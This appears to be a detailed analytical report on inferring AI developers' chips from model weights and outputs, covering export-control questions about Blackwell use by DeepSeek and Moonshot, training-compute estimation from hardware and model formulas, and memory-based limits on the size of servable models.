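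A Hopper match for a recent Qwen or GLM model doesn't show that its developer had no Blackwells, especially if the developer built the model on older weights. Moonshot published Kimi K2.7-Code six weeks before K3, and most of its weights match Hopper because Moonshot built it on an older model. A small part matches the B200 or B300, presumably because Moonshot created that part later, on newer hardware. If Moonshot had only trained the old weights further on Blackwells, the initialization traces would still have matched Hopper.

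### The AMD alternative

Unemployment Labs found one other chip that could produce the same layouts. AMD's MI300X can be configured to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units, and the group confirmed that the chip then reproduces the patterns they had attributed to Blackwell.

The group told the two makers apart by small differences in how their chips perform one of the calculations. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 377 values where an Nvidia chip and an AMD chip would give different results. Owen reports that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases and neither maker's in the other 14. They never matched AMD's result, which excludes AMD for V4-Flash.

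The same test was inconclusive for the other five models. The group still considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to configure a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. It would also be quite a coincidence if several developers had chosen exactly the core counts of Nvidia's newest chips. The remaining doubt matters more for identifying the chip than for export policy, because the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

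### Location, ownership and the law

The weights contain no trace of where a chip was or who owned it. Exporting a Blackwell to China requires a US license, and Unemployment Labs knows of no reports that the US has granted one. But Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in other countries. The group cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. A model initialized there would have the same fingerprint as one initialized on smuggled chips in China.

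Renting isn't necessarily illegal. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* in early December that Chinese companies could even build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad without breaking the law. They also argue that restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in large numbers, so buying and renting are both plausible. Ferreira (2026) reports in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the US government has accused Moonshot of buying Blackwell systems and renting time on foreign clouds. DePue's findings support the claim that Moonshot had access to Blackwells, but they can't show whether it bought them, rented them or did both.

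A Hopper match is even less informative about whether the chips were exported legally. The H800, H100 SXM and H200 all have the same fingerprint, but the US has treated them differently. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips to comply with the export rules of the time. The H100 was already restricted, and the US now allows exports of the H200 under certain conditions. DeepSeek and Moonshot have said they used H800s for their earlier models. The fingerprint is consistent with that, but it would look the same if they had used H100s.

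### Responses and replication

Four days after the report appeared, SecurityLab wrote that no one had yet independently confirmed all its conclusions. DePue has published code and sample weights so that other researchers can repeat some of the experiments.

The physical test on V4-Flash should be fairly easy to repeat with the published weights, the recovered seed and a B300, which researchers can rent. Repeating the full search would take more work, but a skeptic can confirm a match without it, because a seed that reproduces hundreds of rows bit for bit is convincing no matter how researchers found it.

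In July, a White House official made an earlier version of the accusation, saying that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). The later fingerprint favors the official's claim that Moonshot had Blackwells, but it isn't evidence of how Moonshot got them.

### Fingerprints in a model's outputs

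The leading US labs don't publish the weights of their best models, so outsiders can't search those weights for traces of the chips and can only study the models' responses to requests. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, describes a way to identify chips from those responses. The method is mainly intended for customers who pay for a model on one kind of chip and want to check that the provider isn't secretly using a cheaper one.

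The method works because computers round numbers as they calculate. In exact arithmetic, the order of an addition makes no difference, but with rounding it can. Zhang and colleagues give an example that rounds every result to a whole number:

- Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Adding 0.5 gives 101.5, which rounds to 102.
- Adding 0.4 and 0.5 gives 0.9, which rounds to 1. Adding 100.4 gives 101.4, which rounds to 101.

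Chips round much more finely than this, but a language model requires an enormous number of additions. The chip and the software both affect how long sums are divided among processors, so the final results differ slightly. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the same model, prompt and software can give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the model always outputs its most probable token.

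Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of detecting these differences. In one, they adjusted an input until the same model gave different answers under two configurations. For example, an image model might label a picture "frog" in one number format and "plane" in another. This worked well for image models but was unstable for language models, and it needed too much memory.

The other method worked better. They asked a language model to produce random words and recorded the scores it gave to the most likely tokens at each step. They split each score into the parts that a computer stores separately (its sign, exponent and fraction) and trained a simple classifier to recognize the patterns left by each combination of chip and software. Collecting the training samples takes about 60,000 tokens per combination, which costs under $3 at the price Zhang and colleagues assume, less than $0.05 per thousand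 tokens.

How well this works depends largely on whether the tester has the model's weights. A tester who has them can run the same model on each candidate chip and train the classifier on the results. Otherwise, the tester has to train it on other models and hope the same patterns appear in this one.

| Test by Zhang and colleagues on language models | Possible answers | Accuracy | Random guessing |
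|---|---|---|---|
| With weights: A100 or A6000 chip | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| With weights: three chips, two number formats, three software variants | 18 | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| With weights: two chips on cloud servers, with several formats and software setups | 16 | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Without weights: number format only | 4 | 22.7–60.3% | 25% |

In the test with 18 possible answers, the classifier was right every time when the model ran in the BF16 number format. When the model ran in FP16, another 16-bit format, the classifier was right only 64–74% of the time for each combination.

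The last row of the table is the most relevant to closed models, and its results are poor. Accuracy ranged from slightly below chance to about 2.4 times chance. These tests also distinguished only number formats, not chips. A number format can be a clue to the chip, since some chips have special circuits for particular formats, but many chips support the same formats. So these results don't show that an outsider could tell whether, say, Anthropic was serving a particular model on TPUs or Trainium.

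Even with the model's weights, some hardware configurations look the same. Zhang and colleagues couldn't distinguish two similar Nvidia chips, the RTX 8000 and the RTX 2080 Ti, because the chips' calculations gave identical results. But changing the batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, altered the outputs on a single chip so much that the researchers had to analyze each common batch size separately.

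Providers' services add more noise, because they can give different answers to the same question even with random sampling switched off (Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). *Where Greedy Evaluation Noise Comes From* (Ronan, 2026) investigates several possible causes on Blackwell chips, including the order of requests and the state of the server. An outsider who sees a model's outputs change therefore can't assume that the provider has switched chips.

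When the method does work, it identifies the chips answering requests at that moment. A provider can move a finished model to different chips at any time, and it may use several kinds at once. DeepSeek reportedly serves DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's chips, so a correct test of the model's outputs could point to Huawei even though the weights match Blackwell.

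## How is training compute worked out from chips?

A developer can train a small model on the newest chips or a large one on old ones, so identifying a lab's chips is not enough to compare the scale of training runs. Analysts therefore estimate training compute, using either a formula based on the hardware or one based on the model. The two formulas share no inputs, so when a developer publishes enough information for both, analysts can use each estimate to check the other.

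### The two formulas

The hardware formula multiplies what the chips could do at full speed by the share they achieve:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The model formula needs no information about the chips:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. The backward pass then computes how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes two calculations for each layer, each about as large as the forward one. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the second finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed for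 the calculations in the layer before. Together they add four operations, for a total of six. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but it happens only once per large batch of tokens, so the formula leaves it out.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, adds a term for it that grows with the length of the text. The omission matters more for some models than others. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, the formula gives 222 billion FLOP per token. DeepSeek's own count, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), is about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens, or 13% more. For Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, the paper's count is less than 1% above the formula's.

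Choosing the wrong inputs causes much larger errors. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, and using that total instead of the number of active parameters would inflate the result 18-fold. Repeated tokens count each time the model trains on them. Reflection, an AI company, trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which only 13.7 trillion were distinct, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Counting only the distinct tokens would make the estimate 42% too low.

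### An example with 100,000 H100s

Suppose a lab trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, the figure that *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on Turkish legal models, uses to measure its own utilization. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the formula gives

100,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The result is about 6 × 10^26 at the chip's FP8 peak, which is twice as high. Changing any other input changes the result by the same proportion, because the formula multiplies the inputs.

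| Change to the BF16 example | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| FP8 peak instead of BF16 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 60 days instead of 90 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 120 days instead of 90 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 20% utilization instead of 40% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 50% utilization instead of 40% | 3.8 × 10^26 |
| Half the chips idle or doing other work | 1.5 × 10^26 |

Errors in several inputs can compound. If half the chips are on other work and the rest train for 60 days at 30% utilization, the BF16 result falls to 0.8 × 10^26. If all the chips train for 120 days at 50% utilization and the calculation uses the FP8 peak, the result rises to 10 × 10^26, about 13 times as much. An outsider who knew only that the lab owned 100,000 H100s couldn't rule out either figure.

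Utilization varies more than the usual assumption of 30–50% suggests. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a much smaller model, gives an average of 21% for pretraining on A100s, with 31% in the best stretches. The average fell to about 8% in a later training phase.

Even a correct count of the chips in a building may exceed the number used in the training run. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which come in racks of 72. It used 64 chips in each rack and kept the others as spares or for less important jobs. The run therefore occupied 96 racks, and counting every chip in them would give 6,912.

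### Which peak speed to use

The doubling from BF16 to FP8 in the example assumes that utilization stays at 40% of the higher peak. In practice, utilization would probably fall. FP8 speeds up the large multiplications, but DeepSeek kept attention and several other parts of V3 in more precise formats, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. The chips also still have to wait for data from one another.

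V3's training achieved about 385 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip, which is 39% of the BF16 peak but 19% of the FP8 peak. To reach 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the example, each H100 would have to sustain 791 trillion FLOP/s, about twice as much as DeepSeek's chips did. DeepSeek's H800s had slower links than H100s, so another lab might do better. But if all we know about a lab's efficiency is that it trains in FP8, 3 × 10^26 FLOP seems the safer estimate. Utilization is conventionally measured against the BF16 peak, even for FP8 training. Anyone who overlooks this and applies a 40% figure from one run to another chip's FP8 peak may double the estimate.

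Using chip makers' quoted speeds can introduce another factor-of-two error. Nvidia quotes 360 quadrillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats for a rack of 72 GB200 chips, or 5 quadrillion per chip. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that this figure is for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Ordinary training uses dense arithmetic, which doesn't take this shortcut and has half the peak speed, 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip.

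### Checking the formulas on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published the inputs to both formulas for V3. It pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. For this kind of arithmetic, the H800 is as fast as the H100.

1. The model formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. At their full BF16 speed, the chips could have done 2.664 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time.
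3. Dividing the first result by the second gives an implied utilization of 35%.

With DeepSeek's fuller count of 250 billion FLOP per token, the compute rises to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the implied utilization to 39%, which almost exactly matches DeepSeek's own measurement of 38.94%. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also gives a second figure, 43.73%, for the same training. The higher figure counts the relations between all pairs of tokens, although the model uses only the half that relates each token to earlier ones. Two developers could therefore report utilizations almost five percentage points apart for equally efficient runs.

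The published running times also agree. On 2,048 chips, 2.664 million chip-hours take 54 days, and processing 14.8 trillion tokens at the reported rate of 272.8 billion a day takes the same time. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that its account is consistent but doesn't prove it true. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights, but they have no comparable way to count the training tokens.

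If DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours, an analyst who assumed 30–50% of the BF16 peak would have estimated between 2.8 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is 44% above the model formula's result. An analyst who assumed 40% of the FP8 peak would have estimated 2.3 times that result.

### Working backwards from a model to its chips

The same formulas can estimate how many chips a developer used, if its model is public but its hardware isn't:

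Number of chips = training compute ÷ (seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Unemployment Labs used this method to estimate the size of Blackwell clusters, assuming 35% utilization and, for most models, a run of two to three months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, needed about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 35% of the GB200's dense 16-bit peak, that would take about 2,140 chips for 60 days or 1,430 for 90. The group's best estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips therefore fits a two-month run better than a three-month one.

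The best estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so it needs about twice as much arithmetic per token as V4-Pro. Under the group's assumptions, 2,000 chips could train K3 on about 15 trillion tokens in two months, and 3,000 chips could train it on about 33 trillion in three months. The estimates for the other models are smaller, down to 500–600 chips for MiniMax-M3.

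The group tested its arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which matches the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. But the test was easy because V3's utilization, calculated with the model formula, was 35%, exactly what the group assumed, and the run lasted a little under two months. The result doesn't show how far off the method would be for a developer that worked differently.

Two developers have published enough about their Blackwell runs to allow a harder test. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom, a South Korean company, planned its A.X K2 model around 512 B200s for about 70 days. The model has 33 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters. For both models, the table uses the group's assumptions of 35% utilization and 60 to 90 days, with a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, the figure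 Reflection uses for its chips.

| Model | Chips estimated backwards | Chips disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (the group's own test) | 2,000–2,500 | 2,048 H800s |
| A.X K2 | 265–400 | 512 B200s |
| Beam | 550–820 | 6,144 GB300s |

The estimate for Beam is too low by a factor of at least 7.5. The largest part of the error comes from the length of the run, since Reflection finished pretraining in 21.9 days. With that run length, the formula still gives only about 2,240 chips. Inefficiency explains the rest of the gap. Beam's utilization averaged 18%, including the slow periods after restarts, and only 77% of the 21.9 days produced training progress that Reflection kept. The run was interrupted 103 times, and a typical restart took about an hour. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for another 1.7 days.

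A range like those the group gives for the Chinese models would probably not have included Beam's true chip count. The upper ends of those ranges are 2.4 to 3.9 times the top of the best estimates. The Chinese estimates aren't necessarily as far off, because DeepSeek's engineers reached 39% utilization on their H800s and may be better than Reflection's at using Blackwells efficiently. If V4-Pro's training achieved only 20% utilization, the best estimate would rise to between 3,500 and 4,400 chips, still within the group's range of 750 to 6,000. A short run on many more chips is harder to exclude, because the model formula gives the same total compute however long the training took.

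### How large the errors are

Epoch AI prefers the model formula because it doesn't require a guess at utilization, and for Beam such a guess could be far off. An outsider who knew that 6,144 GB300s had pretrained the model for 21.9 days, and who assumed 30–50% utilization, would get between 7.8 and 13 × 10^24 FLOP from the hardware formula. The model formula gives 3.3 × 10^24, so the hardware estimate is too high by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9. With Reflection's measured utilization and lost time, the hardware estimate falls to 3.6 × 10^24, about 8% above the model formula's result.

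Which of its three confidence labels Epoch AI gives an estimate depends on how much an analyst has to assume:

- An estimate is "confident" (a factor of 3) if the developer reports the compute, or reports everything needed to calculate it. Epoch AI normally also gives this label if utilization is the only unknown.
- It may be only "likely" (a factor of 10) if something else is unclear, such as the number format.
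- It is typically "speculative" (a factor of 31) if even the hardware and the training time are guesses within a credible range.

For the 100,000-H100 example, which comes to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a confident estimate would mean a range of roughly 1 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, and a speculative one a range of 0.1 to 95 × 10^26 FLOP.

The hardware method requires little guesswork for *EngGPT2*. Its pretraining took about 235,000 chip-hours on A100s, which each achieved 65.5 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For Beam, utilization was the only unknown, but assuming 40% or more would have overestimated it by more than a factor of 3. The usual range of 30–50% may be too high for new chips, though two or three Blackwell runs are too few to tell.

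Outsiders rarely know the number of active parameters or training tokens for the leading US labs' closed models. When these numbers are unknown, Epoch AI has to estimate training compute from hardware, or sometimes from benchmark scores. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't provide independent evidence of how capable a model is.

### Compute outside the final run

These estimates usually cover only the pretraining run that produced the published model. DeepSeek reported that the full training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 per chip-hour, and noted that this excluded its earlier research and experiments.

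The compute of the final training run excludes experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, which together can use more compute than the run itself. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run (a 90% interval). A lab that used 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for its final run would therefore have used between 3.7 and 12 × 10^26 FLOP altogether. The evidence came mainly from GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, language models from 2020 to 2022, so the multiplier may be different today.

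Reflection, for example, tested each proposed change to its training recipe on a series of smaller models, with up to about 6 billion active parameters. If the largest of these had the same ratio of tokens to parameters as Beam, training it once would take about 7% of the compute used to pretrain Beam. Fifteen such tests would use about as much compute as Beam's pretraining.

Reinforcement learning has also become a much bigger part of training for some developers. Post-training took 5,000 of V3's chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. For Beam, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, more than twice the chip-time of pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP was probably smaller than its share of the chip-time, because for every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 others were running it to produce answers, which leaves much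 of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. An estimate that multiplies Beam's active parameters by its pretraining tokens leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

An analyst who assumes that a lab spent all its computing power on one final training run will overestimate the size of the run when working from the lab's chips, and will underestimate how many chips the lab has when working back from the run.

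### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

The type of chip is only one factor in the hardware formula, and it hasn't been the main reason for the growth in training compute. Epoch AI broke down that growth for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by compute at release.

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× |
| Training time | 1.53× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× |
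| Training compute | 4.17× |

The three factors multiply to about 3.6 rather than 4.17 because Epoch AI doesn't have data on all three for every model. For models with complete data, the combined growth is 4.27-fold, in line with the direct estimate. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, faster chips account for only about 27% of the growth from the three factors. Utilization grew perhaps 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI had figures for just 22 models and left it out of the breakdown.

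At these rates, after three years chips are 2.8 times as fast, and large training runs use 4.8 times as many chips and last 3.6 times as long. So a lab whose chips are one generation behind can make up the difference if it has enough of them or can train for long enough.

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam came out almost two years apart. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Reflection trained Beam on three times as many GB300s, each with more than twice the peak speed of an H800. Both pretraining runs took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the model formula. SK Telecom's A.X K2, which was also trained on Blackwells, took about half as much compute.

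## What does the memory of linked chips say about a model's size?

The memory of the chips that serve a mixture-of-experts model is a better guide to its total size than its training compute, which depends only on the active parameters.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, worked out in 2026 how large a model each generation of chips could serve at a reasonable speed. The limit depends mainly on the combined memory of the chips linked in a scale-up system. He calculated a little over 1 trillion parameters for Nvidia's 8-chip Hopper servers and 20 to 27 trillion for its 72-chip Blackwell racks. A lab can exceed these sizes if it accepts slower or more expensive answers.

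### Why speed limits size

If a model is too large for one scale-up system, an operator can divide its layers among several systems connected in a chain, called a pipeline. Each system runs its layers and passes the results to the next. A longer chain has more memory, but each answer takes longer because a request goes through the systems one after another, waiting at each one while it reads its share of the weights from HBM.

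The chips in a system all read their own memory at the same time, so an 8-chip H100 server can read its 640 GB about as quickly as a single H100 reads its 80 GB. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has 21 times as much memory as that server and takes no longer to read it. Nesov therefore counts memory per system rather than per chip.

The weights share this memory with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far so that the chips don't have to recompute them for each new token. Each request has its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. Serving is cheapest when many requests share each reading of the weights, which requires room for many caches. As a rule of thumb, Nesov gives half the memory to the weights and half to the caches.

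### Deriving the ceiling

Nesov sets a target of 80 tokens per second for each request. He assumes that the operator uses speculative decoding, or multi-token prediction, to guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses in a single pass through the model. If each pass yields three tokens on average, it can take up to 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

Let t be the time one system takes to read its whole memory, and N the number of systems in the chain. During each pass, a request waits for two things:

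1. **The weights.** They fill half of each system's memory, so reading them takes t/2 per system and N × t/2 for the whole chain.
2. **The caches.** At any moment, each system is working on only 1/N of the requests and reads only their caches. This takes t/2 ÷ N per system, which adds up to t/2 for the whole chain, however long it is.

The total is (N + 1) × t/2, which must not exceed 37.5 ms. Therefore

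N + 1 ≤ 75 ms ÷ t

A trillion parameters at four bits each take up half a terabyte. Since half the memory goes to the weights, the maximum number of parameters, in trillions, equals N times the memory of one system in terabytes.

For a GB200 rack, SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 13.4 TB of memory and a combined reading speed of 576 TB per second. Reading all of the memory once takes about 23 ms, and 75 ÷ 23 is about 3.2. N + 1 can therefore be at most 3, which allows two racks and a model of about 27 trillion parameters.

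The table applies the rule to four Nvidia systems, with reading times calculated from the same specifications. Nesov uses slightly different times, such as 20 ms for the H100, but gets the same ceilings at 80 tokens per second. The last column shows the ceilings at 40 tokens per second.

| System | Memory | Time to read it | Longest chain at 80 tokens/s | Ceiling at 80 tokens/s | Ceiling at 40 tokens/s |
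|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server (8 chips) | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion | 3.2 trillion |
| H200 server (8 chips) | 1.13 TB | 29 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 13.4 TB | 23 ms | 2 | 27 trillion | 67 trillion |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 20.0 TB | 35 ms | 1 | 20 trillion | 60 trillion |

At 80 tokens per second, the GB300 has a lower ceiling than the GB200, although it has more memory and reads it at the same speed. The rule assumes that the operator fills all the memory, and a full GB300 takes so long to read that a chain of two misses the target. An operator could leave the extra memory empty and match the GB200's 27 trillion, so the lower ceiling isn't a real disadvantage of the newer chip. The same goes for the H200.

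Other assumptions matter more. Storing the weights in eight bits halves every ceiling. Without the three-token shortcut, even a single full H100 server couldn't write more than about 42 tokens per second. Nesov also leaves out the time for arithmetic and for communication between chips, and he thinks the real speed at these ceilings might be about 60 tokens per second instead of 80. None of this comes near to eliminating the gap between the two generations, because the ceilings for the racks are at least 13 times those for the servers at either speed in the table.

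### Estimated sizes for 2023 to 2026

To estimate the actual sizes of the leading labs' models, Nesov combines the ceilings with guesses about training compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and some ratio of text to model size works best. For a mixture of experts with eight times as many total as active parameters, Nesov estimates that ratio at about 120 training tokens per active parameter, based on Meta's published tests for its Llama 3 models and on research into mixtures of experts.

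At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training compute is then 6 × 120 × (active parameters)², so the best size grows only with the square root of compute. All the sizes in the next table are Nesov's estimates for a typical leading model of each year, not figures from labs.

| Year | Assumed training chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Best active size | Best total size | Ceiling for serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
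| 2023 | 20,000–25,000 A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.17 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 32,000 H100s | 2 × 10^26 | 0.53 trillion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 100,000 H100s | 6 × 10^26 | 0.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2s | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 20–27 trillion |

The first row relies on rumors about GPT-4, which also put its total size at 1.8 trillion parameters, somewhat above the ceiling. Nesov thinks GPT-4 could exceed the ceiling because long chains of reasoning, which make slow models painful to use, weren't yet a concern.

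In 2024, the labs had enough compute for a model more than three times as large as they could serve efficiently. Nesov concludes that they made their models much smaller than their compute warranted. If he is right, calculating the size of a 2024 model from compute alone would have given a figure about three times too high.

This conclusion holds even if the compute was only half the estimate. For 2024, Nesov assumes the chips achieved 40% of their FP8 peak, whereas DeepSeek-V3's training achieved 19%. Halving the compute lowers the best size to about 3 trillion parameters, which is still more than twice the ceiling. The conclusion is more sensitive to the speed. At 40 tokens per second, Hopper servers could handle between 3.2 and 4.5 trillion parameters at four bits, and most of the mismatch disappears. Some of it would return at eight bits, which Hopper chips support directly. So the claim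 depends on the labs having wanted fast service, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, may have exceeded the ceiling. Nesov guesses that it had close to the 7.2 trillion parameters in the table, and that OpenAI released it before there were enough GB200 racks to serve it. At four bits, the weights of such a model fill 3.6 TB, which would take five B200 servers with eight chips each. A pass through all five would take about 68 ms, so even with three tokens per pass the model could write at most 44 tokens per second. With H100 servers, the same calculation gives twelve servers and a limit of about 20 tokens per second.

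GPT-4.5 was known for being slow, which fits this account. But a smaller model could also have been slow if OpenAI had handled very many requests at once or hadn't used the shortcut. A high speed would have been more informative. Nesov says that if GPT-4.5 exceeded 44 tokens per second before the racks were available, it was probably smaller than he thinks.

### Google's and Amazon's larger systems

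Google and Amazon had systems with much more memory than Nvidia's 8-chip servers while most of OpenAI's capacity probably still consisted of those servers. *Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025) compares them:

- An 8-chip Nvidia server has 0.64 to 1.44 TB.
- A rack of Amazon's Trainium2 Ultra, which Anthropic was already using, has 6 TB.
- A 256-chip pod of Google's TPUv7 has 49 TB, more than twice as much as a GB300 rack. Anthropic was due to get about a gigawatt of these in 2026.

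By Nesov's figures, a pod of Google's previous generation, the TPU v6e, has 8 TB of memory. If half the memory is used for 8-bit weights, a Trainium2 rack can hold a model with 3 trillion parameters, a v6e pod 4 trillion, and a TPUv7 pod about 24 trillion.

Nesov argues that this let Google and Anthropic offer larger models earlier. OpenAI could have trained an equally large model, but a company with so many users needs a huge number of racks to serve its main model. Until it had enough, it would have had to limit use of the model or charge much more for it. A lab with fewer users, such as xAI, could manage with fewer racks. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, called Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 the two best models in the world and reported that both relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium for training and inference. This is consistent with Nesov's argument but doesn't show that the models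 were larger than OpenAI's.

He uses the same reasoning to guess the sizes of particular models. He puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at perhaps 3 trillion total parameters, because that would suit a Trainium2 rack. He puts OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 at 300 to 900 billion, and thinks Gemini 3 Pro has several trillion.

Other people's estimates are very different. *Small by Design or by Default?* (Jason, 2026), a blog article written with AI assistance, cites an estimate of about 2 trillion parameters for the Opus models, while Elon Musk has suggested about 5 trillion. Jason also reports hearing on a call with a Google expert that Gemini 3 has only about 1 trillion.

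One critic of Nesov's estimate proposed 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5, arguing that OpenAI would have designed the model for the Blackwell servers it was receiving, and that a B200 server can hold that many parameters at four bits. Nesov replied that computing power was scarce and OpenAI couldn't predict demand, so its main model had to run on all its hardware, including the older Hoppers. They disagree about OpenAI's priorities, which can't be inferred from its chips, and this leaves a range of 300 billion to 2 trillion parameters.

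### Models whose size is public

DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish their models' weights, released much larger models after moving from Hopper to Blackwell. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, 2.4 times as many. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about 1 trillion, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Nvidia. The hardware fingerprints of V4-Pro and K3 match the core count of the GB200 and GB300, the chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

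The models grew, as Nesov's argument predicts, and both newer ones are above his ceilings for Hopper servers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The ceiling rose at least 15-fold between the two generations, while the models grew less than threefold. K3 is at 14% of the lower ceiling for Blackwell racks and V4-Pro is at 8%. Nesov thinks Chinese labs have too little compute to train models with many more active parameters, so the memory of a Blackwell rack probably doesn't limit the size of their models. At 40 tokens per second, both newer models would also be below the ceilings for Hopper servers.

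The ceiling also depends on the chips that run a model rather than the ones that initialized it, and DeepSeek reportedly serves V4 on Huawei chips. But a lab also has to run its model during training, because in reinforcement learning the model writes an enormous number of answers. If it writes slowly, the lab can fit fewer training steps into a few months. A lab that does its reinforcement learning on Blackwell racks can therefore work with a larger model, even if it later serves that model on other chips.

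Meituan's LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as V4-Pro. Meituan says it trained the model on Chinese chips. If that's true, a lab doesn't need Blackwell racks to train a model of this size, and V4-Pro's size is no evidence that DeepSeek had them.

LongCat-2.0 doesn't contradict the memory argument itself, because some Chinese chips also come in large scale-up systems. By Jason's figures, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips with 128 GB each, for a total of 49 TB, about as much as a TPUv7 pod. Each chip reads 3.2 TB per second, so reading all of its memory takes 40 ms. With Nesov's other assumptions, a full system would generate 75 tokens per second, slightly below his target.

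Jason predicted a much lower limit for Chinese models, using a different formula:

Largest model = M ÷ (d + (1 − d)/N)

Here M is the memory of one chip, N is the number of chips and d is the share of the model that every chip needs its own copy of. The rest of the model is split across the chips. For an H200 server with 141 GB per chip, and with d at 5%, the result is 836 billion 8-bit parameters. After allowing for caches, Jason puts the practical limit at about 600 billion, or 1.3 trillion if an operator spreads the model over nine servers. In March 2026, he gave this as the reason leading Chinese models had stopped at about 1 trillion. V4-Pro passed that size in April and K3 in July.

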